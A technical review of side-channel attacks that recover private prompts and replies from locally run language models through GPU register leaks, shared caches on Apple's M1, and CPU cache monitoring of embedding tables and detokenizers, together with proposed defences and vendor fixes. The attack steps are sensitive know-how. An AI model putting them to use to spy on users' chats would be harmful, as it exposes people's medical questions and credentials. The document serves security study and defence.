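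A 28 by 28 image is much smaller than the 224 by 224 pixels that many image networks take, and 256 values would be about 0.5% of a filtered picture of the larger size. An attacker might collect more from a larger network, since it runs for longer and in more workgroups, but the experiment doesn't show how much. The limit on background GPU work that Trail of Bits encountered on phones would also make it hard to capture data from a network that runs once, at a moment the user chooses.

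The network may not run on the GPU at all. Apple devices since the iPhone X also have an NPU, a separate processor built for neural networks, and Apple's software selects which processor runs a model. In the researchers' tests, Apple's image-recognition framework used the GPU on the iPhone X and the NPU on the MacBook Air. The same app could therefore be exposed to this leak on one device but not the other.

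A spy could also read the screen instead of targeting the network. The GPU computes the colour of every pixel in registers, including the pixels of a chat window. The researchers collected small tiles of an app's window and reassembled them in greyscale with an algorithm for solving jigsaw puzzles. Reading a chat this way would require no knowledge of the model, but the researchers give no figures for how legible the text would be.

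### Text from GPT-2 on a desktop card

For text, Pustelnik and colleagues attacked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, running in tinygrad on the NVIDIA card. They chose NVIDIA, reasoning that large language models need data-centre hardware. But the RTX 2070 is a desktop card, and they used the smallest GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters and would fit on a phone. The experiment shows what the leak can do on a desktop computer, and no one has published an equivalent result for a phone or a Mac.

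The attack targets the start of the model. GPT-2 looks up the row *W*[*t*] for token *t* in its embedding table and adds a second list of numbers, *P*[*i*], which depends only on the token's position *i* in the text:

*x* = *W*[*t*] + *P*[*i*]

Both tables are public, so an attacker can compute every possible result in advance. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are 51,463,168 results, each a list of 768 numbers. If a leaked list matches one of them, the attacker knows both the token and its place in the text.

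Suppose each list has only two numbers. "Cat" is (0.2, 0.5) and "dog" is (0.7, 0.1), position 1 adds (0.1, 0.3) and position 2 adds (0.4, 0.2). The four possible sums are:

- "cat" at position 1: (0.3, 0.8)
- "cat" at position 2: (0.6, 0.7)
- "dog" at position 1: (0.8, 0.4)
- "dog" at position 2: (1.1, 0.3)

An attacker who finds only 0.8 can't tell whether it came from "cat" or "dog", but 0.8 followed by 0.4 can only have come from "dog" at position 1.

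GPT-2 has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Its 51 million lists contain about 39.5 billion numbers, but a 32-bit number can take only 4.3 billion different values, which means many numbers must appear in more than one list. The researchers therefore looked for 16 consecutive leaked numbers that all belonged to the same list, in the right order. The NVIDIA card also leaked neighbouring values 16 at a time.

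Whispering Pixels reports 100% accuracy, with no wrong or missing tokens, but does not give the number of tokens tested. The result is much cleaner than the LeftoverLocals transcript. Each token of the reply passes through this step when the model feeds it back in to produce the next. Prompt tokens pass through it too, so the attack can also recover the user's prompt, which LeftoverLocals did not.

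Matching took 22.5 seconds per token on an eight-core desktop computer, so a text of 200 tokens would take 75 minutes. That is slow, but the attacker can copy the data and analyse it later on another machine. The lookup table used about 20 GB of memory and took 8 minutes to build for up to 30 positions. At the same pace, building it for all 1,024 positions would take about four and a half hours, but it would only have to be built once.

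### Models that do not add a position vector

Llama and most other current open models use rotary position embeddings instead of adding *P*[*i*] to the embedding. These encode a token's position later, by rotating some of the vectors that each attention layer compares, so the input to the first layer is usually just the token's row, *x* = *W*[*t*].

This makes the token easier to identify. TinyLlama has 32,000 rows, about 1,600 times fewer than the combinations for GPT-2, and the attacker doesn't need to compute any sums.

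But a match no longer reveals the token's position. If the prompt is "dog bites man", the attacker may learn the three words but not who bit whom. Pustelnik and colleagues found that values from one batch of threads came out in order, but the order of different workgroups was unknown. The attacker could therefore recover the prompt's words out of order during prefill, but could still put the reply in order by noting when each token appeared during decoding.

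The leak also depends on which processor looks up the row. When the CPU does it, the default in the mainstream local programs, no GPU kernel writes the row to memory, so the NVIDIA card would not leak the row itself. But the GPU's first step in a Llama-type model is normally to rescale the row, and the result still depends only on the token. An attacker could prepare a table of rescaled rows, but might have to accept near matches because of rounding. On the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, the row would still pass through registers when a kernel read it.

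All of this follows from how the models work, but the Berlin experiments did not test it. The researchers argue that the attack extends to models with billions of parameters because all language models use some kind of embedding. That seems right for the embedding lookup, but an attacker would need the same version of the model as the victim, because compressing a model changes its numbers slightly and a search for exact matches would then fail.

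### Four proposed defences

Pustelnik and colleagues propose four defences, without measuring how much any of them would slow a device down.

An app can protect itself by setting its registers to zero at the end of each kernel. This needs no help from the GPU's maker, but it works only on the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs. Developers also can't do it directly from high-level code, so they would have to modify the maker's libraries or edit compiled binaries, much as the attacker does.

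The operating system could instead require a privileged service to compile all source code. The service would give each app only a reference to the resulting binary, so that no app could alter it. However, this would make a large, complicated compiler part of the software that the whole system has to trust. Programs that ship with precompiled binaries, as many do for NVIDIA cards, would presumably have to change too.

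A lighter option is for the operating system to inspect every binary and reject any that reads a register before writing to it. Whispering Pixels says that existing tools for this are too large and slow, so somebody would have to write a new one for each type of GPU. The operating system would also have to stop apps from changing their code after the inspection. On the Galaxy phone, an app could change its GPU code in shared memory with immediate effect, so a malicious app might wait until it had passed the inspection to do so.

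The simplest defence is to have the GPU's firmware clear registers whenever a new kernel receives them, which protects every app without changing the apps. Only the manufacturer can add this defence, because GPUs generally run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

### What the manufacturers have fixed

The researchers told Apple and NVIDIA about the flaw in July 2023 and Qualcomm in August. By publication, all three companies had reproduced it and said they were working on fixes.

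Apple's M1 was apparently still leaking in 2026. In the proof of concept behind MITRE's record, both apps ran in sandboxes that should have kept their data apart, but the attacking app recovered a random 128-bit secret exactly. *PT-2026-51825 · Apple · M1 Gpu* (2026), an entry dated 24 June in the database of the security firm Positive Technologies, lists no version with a fix. Apple's fix is in the hardware of its current chips, which does little for someone running a local model on an M1 laptop, and the record does not specify which generation was first to be safe.

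NVIDIA's response is hard to trace. NVIDIA credits Pustelnik with reporting CVE-2024-0093, a flaw in its Linux software that could disclose information. This is likely the register leak, but NVIDIA's bulletin, as copied in the vulnerability database Vulners, does not mention registers. The fix went into software that divides a server's GPU among several virtual machines. The bulletin does not list the fix for the ordinary Linux drivers for GeForce cards, and the entry in GCVE (2024), a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists only the virtual GPU and cloud gaming products as affected. If this is the register leak, it is unclear what NVIDIA did for desktop cards like the one in the GPT-2 experiment.

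Qualcomm does not seem to have published a notice that names this leak, so owners of phones like the Galaxy A52 cannot easily find out whether an update has fixed it.

AMD published the most detail, although the researchers had not tested any of its GPUs. Its bulletin *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, first issued in August 2024, describes the same optional mode as its bulletin on LeftoverLocals. The mode clears registers, so it plainly fits this flaw. As of its 23 February 2026 revision, the bulletin listed a driver with this mode for the integrated graphics in Ryzen 7040 and 8040 laptop processors. For many older Ryzen laptops, it still listed Windows drivers with target dates in late 2025 and no confirmed release.

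## SLAC: watching the GPU through the cache it shares with the CPU

Clearing registers and local memory would stop the leaks described so far, but not an attacker who watches the cache. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues published SLAC, an attack in which a program on the CPU works out which parts of memory the GPU has read. The program never reads the model's data and, in its basic form, doesn't use the GPU at all. The researchers tested it on a Mac with an M1 chip and 8 GB of memory, but the paper doesn't specify whether it was a laptop or a desktop.

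### Earlier attacks through shared caches

Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2020), in *Leaky Buddies*, showed that two programs could send data between a CPU and an integrated GPU through hardware the processors share. They worked on an Intel Core i7-7700K, a desktop processor with an 8 MB cache shared by the CPU cores and the GPU. One covert channel used Prime+Probe on this cache and carried 120 kilobits per second (Kbps) from the GPU to the CPU, with 2% errors. Another used the delays that occur when both processors access the connection to the cache at once, and reached 400 Kbps with 0.8% errors.

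In the version published in 2021, Dutta and colleagues added a simple side channel in which a program on the GPU watched the CPU's use of the cache. To spy on a neural network running on the GPU, a program on the CPU must instead watch the GPU.

Earlier attacks in that direction measured only how much of the cache other programs were using. In a cache-occupancy attack, the attacker repeatedly reads a block of memory about as large as the cache and times each pass. A pass takes longer if other programs have pushed more of the attacker's data out of the cache. Cronin, Gao and colleagues used this method in *An Exploration of ARM System-Level Cache and GPU Side Channels* (2021) to identify the websites a victim visited on Android and iOS devices and on an M1 MacBook Air. Their accuracy reached 95% when the victim visited only sites from a known list.

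Three of the SLAC researchers, Xu, Ding and Fei (2025), had also tried this on Apple's chips in *EXAM*. Their code, running in Safari, identified which of 100 websites someone had opened in Chrome with 87% to 90% accuracy on the M1, M1 Pro and M3 Pro. On an M1 MacBook Air, they could also recognise a single large digit on the screen with 91% accuracy, because the GPU's memory use depended on what it was drawing. That measurement took about five minutes, and even a mouse movement could spoil it.

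Total cache use reveals very little about a language model's text. All rows of an embedding table are the same size, so looking up "cancer" uses as much of the cache as looking up "weather". To tell the two apart, the attacker has to find out which cache sets the GPU used.

### Why the GPU's reads are visible

The M1's fast CPU cores share a 12 MB L2 cache. The 8 MB system-level cache sits behind L2, and the GPU also uses it. When the CPU loads data from main memory, the data goes into L2 and reaches the system-level cache only when newer data pushes it out of L2. Data the GPU reads goes straight into the system-level cache and pushes out whatever was there, including an attacker's data.

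A GPU read doesn't change the system-level cache if L2 already has a copy of the data, because the GPU reads that copy instead. But TinyLlama's embedding table is about 131 MB, more than ten times the size of L2, so most of its rows won't be in L2. Reading a row that is still in one of the GPU's own caches might also leave no new trace. The model reads all its weights between one token and the next, though, which probably pushes the old row out of those caches.

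The time the CPU takes to load a piece of data reveals where that data was stored. In the EXAM experiments, Xu, Ding and Fei measured about 220 ticks on a home-made timer for loads from the system-level cache and about 430 for loads from main memory.

To find which addresses map to the same cache set, Xu and colleagues filled the cache with known lines, had the GPU read one test line, and checked from the CPU which known lines were gone. Two test lines that pushed out the same known lines had to belong to the same set. Repeating this for enough memory to cover the whole cache gave 4,096 groups of addresses, one per set.

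The researchers then looked up the physical addresses in each cluster and searched for a rule that would produce the same clusters. They found 12 functions, each of which combines several address bits into one bit of the set number, giving 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets. macOS hides physical addresses from ordinary programs, but an attacker doesn't need them because it can sort its own memory into sets using timing measurements alone.

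The two papers disagree about how the M1 chooses a set. EXAM concluded that the lowest 13 bits of an address do not affect the choice. If that were true, all the lines of a 4 KB embedding row would compete for one set of 16 lines, and the attack on TinyLlama could not work as described. EXAM based its conclusion on a test in which addresses 8 KB apart could fill about 90% of the cache. Such addresses would also fill that much if each bit of the set number combined a low address bit with several higher ones, so the newer result could fit both sets of measurements.

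### Filling the cache from the CPU or the GPU

Before each measurement, the attacker must fill all 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 lines of the system-level cache with its own data. A program that runs only on the CPU has to do this indirectly. It loads 65,536 lines of its own memory into L2, and some of them overflow into the system-level cache. It then loads a second batch of data to push the rest out of L2.

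To keep the second batch small, the attacker picks lines that use only 512 of the 8,192 sets in L2. Each set has room for 12 lines, so the attacker needs 512 × 12 = 6,144 extra lines instead of about 98,000. But the chosen lines are spread over 8,192 pages of memory, or 128 MB. When the researchers spread them over twice as many pages, macOS often moved some pages during the attack, and the attacker's lines no longer matched the right sets.

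An attacker with GPU access can fill the cache directly, with one GPU thread for each line. A first kernel writes to the lines, which removes any old copies from the CPU's caches, and a second kernel reads the lines into the system-level cache. In both versions, the CPU does the final timing because Apple's GPUs have no timer precise enough.

| | CPU only | With GPU access |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fill the cache | 7 ms | 0.7 ms |
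| Average time to check it afterwards | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Cache sets used to send one bit | 4 | 1 |
| Bits sent per round | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Covert-channel speed | 62.5 Kbps | 400 Kbps |

Filling the cache from the CPU causes more errors. With one cache set per bit, the receiver read only 88% of bits correctly, so the researchers used four sets per bit to get above 99%. The GPU fills the cache ten times faster than the CPU does, but using it makes the covert channel only 6.4 times faster, partly because checking the cache takes just as long.

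### From a cache group to a word

With 128-byte cache lines, each 4 KB row of TinyLlama's embedding table covers:

4,096 / 128 = 32 lines

These 32 lines go into 32 neighbouring sets, one line in each. Because the rows are all the same size and start at regular intervals, the sets fall into 4,096 / 32 = 128 non-overlapping groups. Each token belongs to exactly one group.

When the GPU looks up a token during decoding, the attacker should lose one cache line from each of the 32 sets in that token's group. Other activity, such as drawing the screen, also pushes out a few lines per set, but that number is fairly stable. The attacker measures it separately, subtracts it, and picks the group with the most missing lines. The CPU-only attacker identified the correct group for 99.2% of TinyLlama's lookups, and the attacker with GPU access for 99.7%.

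Learning which of 128 groups a token belongs to gives the attacker log₂ 128 = 7 bits of information. Identifying one of 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits, so the cache reveals roughly half the bits the attacker needs. An average group contains 32,000 / 128 = 250 tokens.

Xu and colleagues reduced that number by considering only the 3,000 most frequent tokens, which made up over 95% of the tokens in their test prompts. This leaves 3,000 / 128, or about 23 candidates per lookup. The attacker then asks its own copy of the same model which candidate is most likely to come next:

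x̂ₜ = arg max P(x | x̂₁, …, x̂ₜ₋₁), over all x in Cₜ

Here *Cₜ* is the set of candidates for position *t*, *x̂₁* to *x̂ₜ₋₁* are the tokens recovered so far, and *P* is the probability the copy assigns each candidate.

Suppose the attacker has recovered "Diabetes is often treated with" and the next group contains "insulin", "river" and "Tuesday". The copy will give "insulin" by far the highest probability. If the group also contained "exercise", the attacker would have to use the copy's probabilities to choose between two sensible words and might choose the wrong one.

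At the start of a reply, the attacker has no earlier text to draw on, so they try every combination of candidates for the first three tokens and keep the most probable one. With 23 candidates per position, that is 23³, or about 12,000 combinations. A fourth token would raise the number to about 280,000, and the researchers found that going beyond three tokens improved accuracy very little.

### Recovering the prompt's topic

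Because prefill mixes the lookups for all the prompt's tokens, Xu and colleagues tried to recover only one keyword from each prompt. The keyword was one of 1,000 common diseases in one test and one of 100 stock tickers in the other.

Most of the keywords were three to eight tokens long. The attacker recorded in advance which groups each keyword used, then kept every keyword whose groups all appeared in the measurement. If several remained, it chose one at random.

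This attack should work best on short prompts. If tokens are spread randomly over the groups, a prompt that touches 20 of the 128 groups has a (20/128)⁵ chance, or about 1 in 10,000, of touching all the groups of an unrelated five-token keyword, so a false match is unlikely even with 1,000 diseases on the list. A prompt of 100 different tokens would touch about 70 groups, and around 47 of the 1,000 diseases would match by chance. Someone who pastes in a long medical report would probably be safe from this form of the attack.

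### Accuracy with and without GPU access

The researchers also attacked GPT-2 Medium, a model with about 350 million parameters. Its rows are half as long as TinyLlama's, which gives 256 groups and about 12 candidates per lookup.

| What the attacker recovered | Model | CPU only | With GPU access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in the prompt | TinyLlama | 76.3% | 91.5% |
| Disease in the prompt | GPT-2 Medium | 78.2% | 93.4% |
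| Stock ticker in the prompt | TinyLlama | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| Stock ticker in the prompt | GPT-2 Medium | 81.2% | 94.8% |
| Reply tokens, disease questions | TinyLlama | 70.5% | 75.7% |
| Reply tokens, disease questions | GPT-2 Medium | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Reply tokens, stock questions | TinyLlama | 73.4% | 78.7% |
| Reply tokens, stock questions | GPT-2 Medium | 85.3% | 88.9% |

GPU access gives cleaner measurements, which help most with keywords, because a single missed group rules out the correct keyword and a falsely detected group can let a wrong one through. For replies, both attackers nearly always find the right group, and most errors come from choosing the wrong token within it. A wrong choice also gives the copy the wrong context for every later token.

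An accuracy of 70% doesn't show how much of the reply leaked through the cache. The attacker's copy is the same model that wrote the reply, so it would guess some tokens correctly without any measurements, and Xu and colleagues do not report how many. On the other hand, the copy sees only the recovered reply and not the prompt. An attacker who had already found the keyword could give it to the copy, which might well improve the guesses.

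The researchers also attacked graph neural networks, which process data about connections, such as friendships in a social network. Using measurements averaged over many runs, the CPU-only attacker recovered 90% to 98% of the connections in five public datasets. Of the connections the attacker reported, 87% to 99.8% were real.

### What a real attacker would still have to solve

The most serious difficulty is timing. Xu and colleagues fill the cache just before the embedding kernel runs and check it just after. But in a working chat program, the first layer starts reading its weights through the same cache almost immediately after the embedding kernel finishes.

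TinyLlama's 1.1 billion weights take up about 2.2 GB at two bytes each, so reading them for each token would fill the 8 MB cache more than 260 times. At ten tokens per second, the model would replace the cache's contents in less than 0.4 milliseconds. The attacker's check takes about 5 milliseconds, so the trace of the lookup would be gone long before the check finished. The attacker would have a similar problem filling the cache beforehand, because the next lookup begins just after the last layer stops reading.

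The paper does not explain how a background program would find the right moment or hold back the other kernels. An attacker with GPU access might be able to create a pause by sending long kernels of its own, but the paper does not demonstrate this. The accuracy figures therefore apply to an attacker who can measure around each lookup, and are probably too high for one who watches a model running at full speed.

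The attacker also has to learn where the embedding table is. The cache groups depend on physical addresses, which generally change each time a program loads the model, so the attacker must make the victim's copy of the model look up known tokens and record which group each one uses. A local server that accepts prompts from any program might allow this. At about 14 milliseconds per measurement, measuring 3,000 tokens would take at least 42 seconds, and the attacker would have to start again if the operating system moved the table.

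The prompt attack works only if the keyword is on the attacker's list. Every test prompt contained exactly one listed disease or ticker. A real user might ask about two diseases, misspell one or ask about something else, and the attacker cannot reliably tell when this has happened.

Both models were small, and it is unclear whether larger ones would leak more or less. A model with 4,096 numbers per row, at two bytes each, has 8 KB rows that cover 64 sets. That leaves only 64 groups, so the attacker would have about 47 candidates among 3,000 tokens. But a larger model also predicts its own text better, which would help the attacker choose among them. Compression might make the groups less regular, because the method relies on row sizes that are powers of two, and compressed rows often have other sizes.

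The attack also requires the GPU to do the lookup, and mainstream local programs don't use the GPU for this by default. Other software could interfere too. In the earlier occupancy experiments, Xu, Ding and Fei found that text pages and code editors had little effect, but video calls and video playback used too much of the cache to allow useful measurements.

### Newer Apple chips

Xu and colleagues tested SLAC only on the M1. They expect it to work on the M1 Pro, M1 Max and M2 because these chips have the same general design, but an attacker would first have to work out how each chip assigns addresses to cache sets.

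They are less sure about the M3, which introduced Dynamic Caching. On earlier chips, a GPU kernel reserves a fixed amount of on-chip memory before it starts. The M3's GPU instead assigns this memory as the kernel runs, so less of it sits unused. That could leave more room for recently read data inside the GPU, so repeated reads of the same row might leave no trace in the system-level cache. But the GPU still has to fetch each row from outside the first time, and that read would presumably be visible.

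The EXAM results give some reason to think that newer chips are vulnerable too. On an M3 Pro, a web page running in Chrome could distinguish black from white pixels with 94% accuracy by measuring how much of the shared cache the GPU used. It is not known whether an attacker can see individual cache sets on M3 chips, and SLAC has not been tried on an iPhone.

### Possible defences

The most direct defence is to divide the cache so that one program can't push out another's data. Dutta and colleagues suggest this for Intel's chips but do not measure how much it would slow them down. Each program would have less cache, which could slow games and other software that reuses data often. A language model might not slow down much, since its weights are far too large to stay in an 8 MB cache anyway.

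Dividing the cache between the CPU and the GPU should stop the CPU-only attack. But an attacker with GPU access could still fill the GPU's part, which the model also uses, and then perhaps check it from the CPU. To block that attack, the chip would also have to divide the cache between programs.

The chip could also use a secret key to randomise the mapping from addresses to cache sets. The M1's mapping is complicated but fixed, so an attacker can learn it once. If the key changed regularly, the attacker would have to measure the table again after every change. To help against SLAC, the key would have to change faster than an attacker can profile the tokens, which takes under a minute at the speeds above. Each change would force the chip to move or discard cached data, and computing the mapping could slow every access. Randomisation would leave total cache use visible, so it would not stop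 occupancy attacks.

Attackers have repeatedly found ways around defenses that make timers less precise. Browser makers reduced timer precision to between 50 microseconds and 1 millisecond, but Cronin and colleagues could still identify websites by timing long passes through the cache. Hetterich and Schwarz (2022), in *Branch Different*, carried out cache attacks from unprivileged apps on iOS and macOS, even though ordinary programs on Apple's processors can't access the most precise hardware counter.

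A program can make its own clock by having one thread count continuously while another accesses memory. Dutta and colleagues did this on Intel's GPU, using 224 threads to increment a counter in local memory. Preventing this would mean restricting features that many programs use to share work between threads.

Cache masking is the only defence whose effect on performance has been measured on these chips. Xu, Ding and Fei ran a program that kept reading a 12 MB block of memory in a pattern that fills the system-level cache, so an attacker could no longer see how much of the cache other programs used. In a standard benchmark, this slowed single-core tasks by less than 5% and multi-core tasks by less than 10%. They did not measure its effect on battery life or the speed of a language model. They tested masking only against occupancy attacks, and it might not refill the cache quickly enough to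 hide a single lookup.

A program can protect itself in software by hiding which row it needs, but the SLAC paper does not test any defence. Xu and colleagues released their attack code for other researchers to study. They do not mention telling Apple about the attack, and Apple does not appear to have responded publicly.

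## Token lookups on the CPU: leaks that GPU protection does not stop

The M1 attack worked because the GPU read the embedding table. Most programs that run models locally do that lookup on the CPU, which also turns the reply's token numbers back into text. A program that monitors the CPU's caches can therefore recover text without using the GPU, and clearing GPU memory does not stop it.

llama.cpp, the engine inside Ollama and many other local programs, keeps the embedding table in main memory for a practical reason. In Llama 3.1 8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters, the table has 128,256 rows of 8 KB, or about 1 GB at 16 bits per number. The model needs only one row for each token. Sending 8 KB to a graphics card takes almost no time, while storing the table there would use up a gigabyte of the card's memory for very little gain.

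Gao and colleagues ran ten local programs, including LM Studio, Ollama and GPT4All, on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA card. With the GPU in use, they recovered text from nine of them at default settings. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which does the token lookup on the GPU. These results are evidence against the statement by Weiss and colleagues that the embedding table stays on the GPU whenever the whole model fits there, which would make attacks on the table fairly rare.

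### A model file that two programs can read

A program can copy a model file into its own memory or map it. When a program maps a file, the operating system assigns the contents a range of memory addresses and loads each part when the program first needs it. Programs that map the same file share one physical copy. This saves time and memory. In August 2026, Debian's manual page for *llama-server*, the server program in llama.cpp, still listed mapping as the default.

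In the attack by Gao and colleagues, a spy program maps the same model file without changing it, and so shares physical memory with the model's embedding table. Because the file format is public, the spy can work out where each row begins and use Flush+Reload on one cache line per row. It needs no special privileges and never sends the model a prompt.

Watching a whole vocabulary at once was difficult on recent Intel processors. On a Core i9-13900K, a desktop chip, a standard version of Flush+Reload produced about 5.6 million false hits per second. This processor scans the data a program reads for anything that looks like a memory address, then fetches whatever is stored there, and the spy's list of addresses triggered these fetches. Gao and colleagues stored the list in a form the processor did not recognise as addresses, which reduced the false hits enough for the attack to work.

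Gao and colleagues' published design also divides the rows among 15 threads that run continuously. The 13900K can run 32 threads at once, so the spy would occupy nearly half of them. They call the attack stealthy because it never contacts the model, but a user who opened the task manager would have a good chance of noticing it.

### Putting the tokens in order

During decoding, the hits arrive in the order of the reply. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, they were about 10 milliseconds apart. (The paper prints 10 microseconds, but it also reports a rate of 100 tokens per second.)

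The steady pace helps the attacker correct mistakes. Suppose the spy records "Insulin" at 0 milliseconds, "lowers" at 10, "Tuesday" at 14, "blood" at 30 and "sugar" at 40. "Tuesday" does not fit the 10-millisecond spacing, so it is probably a false hit. The spy recorded nothing at 20 milliseconds, so it probably missed a token there, perhaps "your". Gao and colleagues trained a language model to make such corrections, using ordinary text with added regular timestamps, false hits and gaps. They needed no recordings from the victim's computer.

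The cache measurements account for most of the accuracy of reconstructed replies. When Gao and colleagues joined the recorded tokens together without a correcting model, the similarity to the real reply fell by only 10.3 percentage points.

Prompts are harder to recover because the CPU looks up their tokens' embedding rows in parallel during prefill, too quickly for the spy to see which came first. The spy learns which tokens are in the prompt but not their order, and a prompt of 24 different tokens has 24!, or about 6 × 10²³, possible orders.

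A second language model chooses among them using the jumbled tokens and the recovered reply. Replies often repeat part of the question. If the jumble contains "aspirin", "warfarin", "with" and "interact", a reply that begins "Aspirin can interact with warfarin" suggests the question's probable word order. Removing the reply from this step lowered the similarity by 17.1 points, and removing the second model lowered it by 46.4 points.

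### How much text came back

Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting how many characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the recovered text into the original. In attacks on llama.cpp with five models, the average similarity was 94.8% for replies, or roughly one wrong character in 19, and 82.7% for prompts.

The average similarity is much lower for long prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 91.4% for questions averaging 12 tokens and 33.2% for prompts averaging 180 tokens. The spy may still have most of the words of a long prompt, but the second model can no longer put them in the right order.

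Gao and colleagues also report recovering the meaning of 99.9% of prompts. They counted a prompt as recovered if its similarity in meaning to the original passed a threshold, which they chose from the votes of 100 people who judged whether recovered sentences gave away the private content of the originals. This figure is of little use for judging the cache leak itself, because in a separate test, a model that saw only the recovered reply, and no cache data from the prompt, still passed the threshold for 95.8% of prompts. Character similarity is more informative here, since it rose from 55.2% with the reply alone to 76.2% with the cache data added.

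Adiletta and Sunar (2025) described a simpler attack on the embedding table in *Spill The Beans*, also published in May 2025. Their spy checked about 200 chosen tokens in turn, because with a longer list, rows left the cache before the spy returned to them. They used a computer with an Intel Comet Lake processor, which they describe as a server CPU, and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 Super. The attack worked best on API keys, the long random codes that give programs access to online accounts. These keys use relatively few kinds of token, and the spy recovered 80% to 90% of a key from one appearance. Recovering the whole key took 18 appearances with a list of 200 tokens and 9 with a list of 400. For English text, the spy recovered up to 40% of the tokens, but it was checking for the most common ones, such as "the" and "and", which reveal little. Adiletta and Sunar suspected that the GPU's lookups were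 visible through memory that NVIDIA's software shares with the CPU. But they were running llama.cpp, so it is more likely that the CPU was doing the lookups itself.

### Reading the reply as it becomes text

The detokenizer's table is in the chat program's private memory, so a spy can't map it. Weiss and colleagues combined two cache measurements to get around this.

The first attack targets the program's code, which is easier to watch than its data because programs share library code by default. The spy uses Flush+Reload on the function that turns a token into text, so a hit means that the model has just produced a token. In a test, the spy detected 97.66% of 1.2 million calls to this function, with no false alarms.

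This reveals when a lookup happens but not which token was looked up. To narrow down the token, the spy immediately uses Prime+Probe on the L1 data cache, the smallest and fastest cache in a CPU core. This cache has 64 sets on the tested processors. Each core has its own L1 cache, so the spy has to run on the same core as the chat program at the same time. Simultaneous multithreading, which Intel calls Hyper-Threading, makes this possible by letting one core run two threads at once.

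The measurement is very coarse. If tokens are spread evenly over 64 sets, each set corresponds to about 500 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000, or about 2,000 in Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256. A program trained to identify the token from a single measurement did so correctly less than 1% of the time.

Weiss and colleagues therefore sorted the tokens into 64 groups with similar cache patterns and gave each group a symbol. A reply becomes a string of symbols, such as 12, 7, 31, 4, which a language model translates into English. Many sentences could produce the same few symbols, but over a longer text only some of the possible readings make sense. The translation still often worked even though about a quarter of the measurements ended up in the wrong group.

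The attacker first has to learn which patterns belong to which tokens on the victim's machine by sending prompts to the local model server and watching the replies. On a laptop, this took about six minutes with 250 prompts that asked the model to repeat chosen tokens, and just over 55% of the openings reconstructed later counted as successes. Ordinary questions attract less attention, but reaching 53% took about 7,650 of them over roughly three hours. Unlimited profiling gave 57.5%, so more prompts would add little.

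Restarting the server changes the memory layout, which makes the profile useless for later replies but does not protect earlier ones. Although training the translation models took up to four days, an attacker could record the measurements first and decode them after the server had shut down.

### What counted as a success

Weiss and colleagues tested two models, Phi-3-mini and Llama 3, with two software libraries on an Intel laptop and an Intel desktop. These are the lowest and highest success rates across the eight combinations, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini:

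| Type of text | First 32 tokens | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| General conversation (UltraChat) | 25.5–61.6% | 56.7–87.4% |
| Medical answers (ChatDoctor) | 34.2–84.7% | 59.8–92.9% |
| Program code (Code-Alpaca) | 50.1–90.2% | 49.4–95.9% |

Phi-3-mini's replies leaked more than Llama 3's in every combination, probably because its vocabulary is a quarter the size, so fewer tokens share each cache set.

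The judge was lenient, since its instructions for general conversation were to accept a reconstruction that matched the original's topic, structure or even style. It accepted a sentence about cyanobacteria and fungi as a reconstruction of one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome, although someone reading it would not have learned which illness the user had asked about. Presumably it did so because the rest of the sentence, about shared symptoms, was correct.

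Exact recovery was much less common. At best, 18.4% of openings in general conversation and 36.1% of openings in medical answers were recovered without a wrong character. No combination recovered more than 1% of whole replies exactly.

For most of these tests, the researchers recorded each token's cache pattern 50 times and assembled the recordings into replies from existing collections of text, rather than observing a model running at normal speed. Their only test on a live system was against OpenClaw, a popular agent program, running Phi-3-mini locally. In that test, 30.1% of openings counted as successes, about half the 61.6% in the matching desktop test. It used 25,000 prompts, which would take about ten hours at the pace of the profiling tests. On a newer laptop processor, the Core i9-13950HX, the success rates for openings were 38.4% with Phi-3-mini and 32.0% with Llama 3, even though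 these tests also used assembled recordings.

The detokenizer leaks only the reply, but the tokenizer's lookups can leak the prompt too. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered 287 of 500 short questions exactly from llama.cpp running Llama 3.2 on an Intel server. Their attacker controlled the server's operating system and could block the program's access to chosen pages of memory to detect when the program tried to use them. An ordinary laptop app cannot do this, so the result does not show that such an app could exploit the tokenizer's leak.

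### Which laptops and phones are exposed

The two attacks on local chat programs need different things from the victim's device:

| | Shared model file (Gao and colleagues) | Detokenizer (Weiss and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Text recovered | prompts and replies | replies |
| Shared memory | the model file | a software library's code |
| Position of the spy | any core | same core, with simultaneous multithreading |
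| Access to the model service | no | yes, to learn the patterns |
| Processors tested | three Intel desktop chips | two Intel laptop chips and one desktop chip |

Both spy programs use an x86 instruction that removes a chosen line from the cache. Intel and AMD laptops have this instruction, and ordinary programs are allowed to use it. The model-file attack also worked on Windows 11 and from inside a Docker container. It targeted 12th- to 14th-generation Intel chips, and many laptops have closely related chips. These laptops are therefore probably exposed if they run llama.cpp with default settings and the spy program can open the model file. On Windows and Linux, a program can usually open any file belonging to the user who started it, unless it runs in a sandbox.

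Weiss and colleagues list 638 Intel processors with simultaneous multithreading, released between 2015 and 2024. From the 12th generation on, only the faster cores in Intel's consumer chips have it, so the spy recovers nothing while the chat program runs on a slower core. Intel then removed the feature from some newer laptop chips, including the Core Ultra 200V series. These chips should be safe from the detokenizer attack in its published form, but not from an attack through the model file. Many AMD laptops also have simultaneous multithreading, but neither group tested an AMD processor.

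Macs with Apple's own chips, Snapdragon laptops and nearly all phones use Arm processors without simultaneous multithreading or the x86 instruction for removing lines from the cache. Gao and colleagues expect their attack to work with other ways of removing lines, such as loading enough data to push them out. Doing that for tens of thousands of rows between one token and the next would be much slower. Phones also normally stop one app from opening another's private files, so a spy could not map a model stored there. Neither group tried its attack on a phone.

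### Keeping the model file private

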